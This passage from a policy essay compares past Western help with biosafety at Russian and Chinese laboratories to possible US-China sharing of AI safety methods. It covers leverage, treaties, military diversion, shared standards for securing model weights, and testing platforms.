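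Money gave the Americans much of their influence in Russia. Scientists there were so poorly paid that a small grant could secure a promise, an audit and a visit. China's leading AI companies aren't poor in that way. They need advanced chips most from the United States, but Washington has kept chips out of the safety talks. An American offer of safety methods would have to be attractive in itself, and would probably not secure regular access to a laboratory. Wuhan is the closer precedent, because China paid for the laboratory there and could refuse outsiders access once it had what it wanted.

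The law differs too. When the United States made Russian directors promise to do no offensive work, their government had already made the same promise under the Biological Weapons Convention. A donor who discovered such work could stop paying and accuse the recipient of breaking the treaty. No treaty bans military AI in general. The American and Chinese armed forces both want it, and Xi and Trump have discussed only how far humans must stay in control. If Washington asked a Chinese company not to pass a shared method to the army, international law wouldn't require the company to agree, and Washington wouldn't demand the same of American companies.

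Some AI safety methods are likely to be diverted to military use. A donor to Russian laboratories could hope that none of its help reached a weapons programme, but a government that shares AI safety methods should assume that a rival's armed forces will use whatever they find helpful. It should share only what would still be worth sharing on that assumption.

The lack of a ban has one advantage. Russia could accuse the United States of treaty violations in Ukraine because a treaty existed, and it based a complaint to the Security Council on an ordinary laboratory grant. AI cooperation could not draw quite the same accusation. But critics at home could say that the government was helping a rival's army, and they might be able to prove it.

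### Whether the comparison is worth making

*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between biological and AI risks outweigh the similarities. In the comments, one reader objected that the two can't be weighed against each other in general, because a comparison is good or bad only for a particular purpose. He and the author, for example, might be very alike to someone who studies hearts but very different to someone who recommends films. The author replied that few people use the comparison so carefully. He did not object to saying that countries may pursue AI, like biological weapons, because it seems powerful and without appreciating the danger. But he strongly opposed other uses of the comparison, such as claiming that AI needs to be regulated the way pathogens are.

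The reader's point is the more useful one here, because the laboratory cases answer some questions about AI much better than others.

The laboratory cases are most useful for understanding how governments bargain. France lost its influence when it delivered the building, and a supplier of chips, software or training would face the same problem if it handed everything over at the start. Russia kept some institutes closed, French officials had no way to respond to a breach, and laboratories attracted suspicion because a defence ministry paid for them. In each case the outcome depended on what the two sides wanted and could withhold from each other, not on virology, and governments will behave in much the same way over AI. There are few other records of states helping rivals to handle a dual-use technology more safely over many years, and this one includes failures as well as successes.

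RAND prefers the precedent of the locks on nuclear weapons. That case is closer to AI in some ways, because the United States was helping its chief rival and did not have to build anything there. But the locks did one job, and Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons. Laboratories are more complex, with staff, routines and changing research plans, and in that respect they resemble AI companies more than locks do.

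Someone who rejects the comparison can reply that bargaining is easier than predicting what sharing a safety method will do. A government needs to know whether sharing it will reduce accidents, by how much, and how it will affect the rival's power. The laboratory cases provide either no evidence on these questions or misleading evidence. They include no measured fall in accidents that AI researchers could use as a guide. Biosafety also has advantages that AI lacks: the dangers it deals with are fairly well understood, its methods are old, its practitioners are protecting their own lives, and a treaty forbids the worst use. Readers would be better off not knowing about the laboratory cases than wrongly concluding from them that safety is a known product one country can ship to another.

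This objection is right about the size of the risk and the effect of the help. Neither the numbers in the earlier inequality nor the assumption that training works can be carried over from laboratories to AI. But the objection doesn't weaken the evidence about access, leverage and political exposure. If anything, the differences between laboratories and AI make those problems worse. A donor with no money to offer, no ban to invoke and little to see on a visit should expect less influence than the United States had in Russia.

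### Help that would outlast good relations

Joint research, regular visits and oversight committees stopped when relations soured or one side lost interest. The measures that lasted were either finished physical changes or programs that the recipient could run by itself and had its own reasons to keep. Vector kept its fences and cameras, and Kazakhstan's anthrax factory stayed dismantled. The instructors who had trained in Lyon and Galveston built a course that Wuhan could run without help from either place.

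Shared standards are the AI proposal closest to the laboratory cases. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. Coordination is less exposed to politics because neither side has to admit the other's staff. The paper cites international encryption standards, which countries agreed on while each built and protected its own systems. An agreed definition of an AI incident, or a common scale for rating how dangerous a model is, could survive a breakdown in official talks as long as regulators in each country were already using it.

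A related proposal from Bucknall and colleagues is closer to biosecurity. They suggest that countries develop common standards for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a thief who copies them has the model. The standards would include ways for an outsider to confirm that the protection is adequate without seeing the weights, and each company would keep its own security measures secret. Such standards resemble the locks and inventories that the Pentagon paid for, and both governments have a reason to keep dangerous models away from criminals. Better protection would also make a Chinese military model harder for American spies to steal, so even this form of help has some disadvantage for the donor.

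Free testing software resembles the training of instructors, because a Chinese laboratory that has learned to use it can go on using it and teach others, whatever happens between the governments. Britain's AI safety institute has published a platform for testing models called Inspect, and a foundation in Singapore has published one called Moonshot. An international group of government institutes has used both in a trial of joint testing. Bucknall and colleagues think that general platforms like these carry little risk of exposing national secrets. The tests that people run on them may carry more, particularly tests that measure skill at cyberattacks.

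Personal contacts have also lasted, for example at the nuclear security centre outside Beijing. RAND argues that earlier contact between specialists helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on nuclear locks, and that a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. AI researchers could keep in touch by writing joint reviews of the evidence. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety, published in interim form in May 2024. Such reviews reveal few secrets because they deal mostly with published work, and they give experts a reason to keep talking when their governments are not.

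A shared computing centre for safety research would be more like the grants than like the Wuhan building, if the donor kept control of the machines. The donor could see roughly how much computing its partners used and could cut them off, so it would keep the influence that France lost. But cutting them off would end the help, and the political record suggests that someone would eventually do it. If the donor gave the rival its own chips instead, the help would last longer but the donor would have no influence. Donors of laboratories faced the same choice between keeping influence over the recipient and providing help that lasts.

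The dismantled anthrax factory has no good equivalent in AI. Engineers could remove the factory's equipment and see that it was gone. A developer could delete a dangerous model in front of foreign witnesses, but the witnesses would not know whether a copy existed elsewhere.
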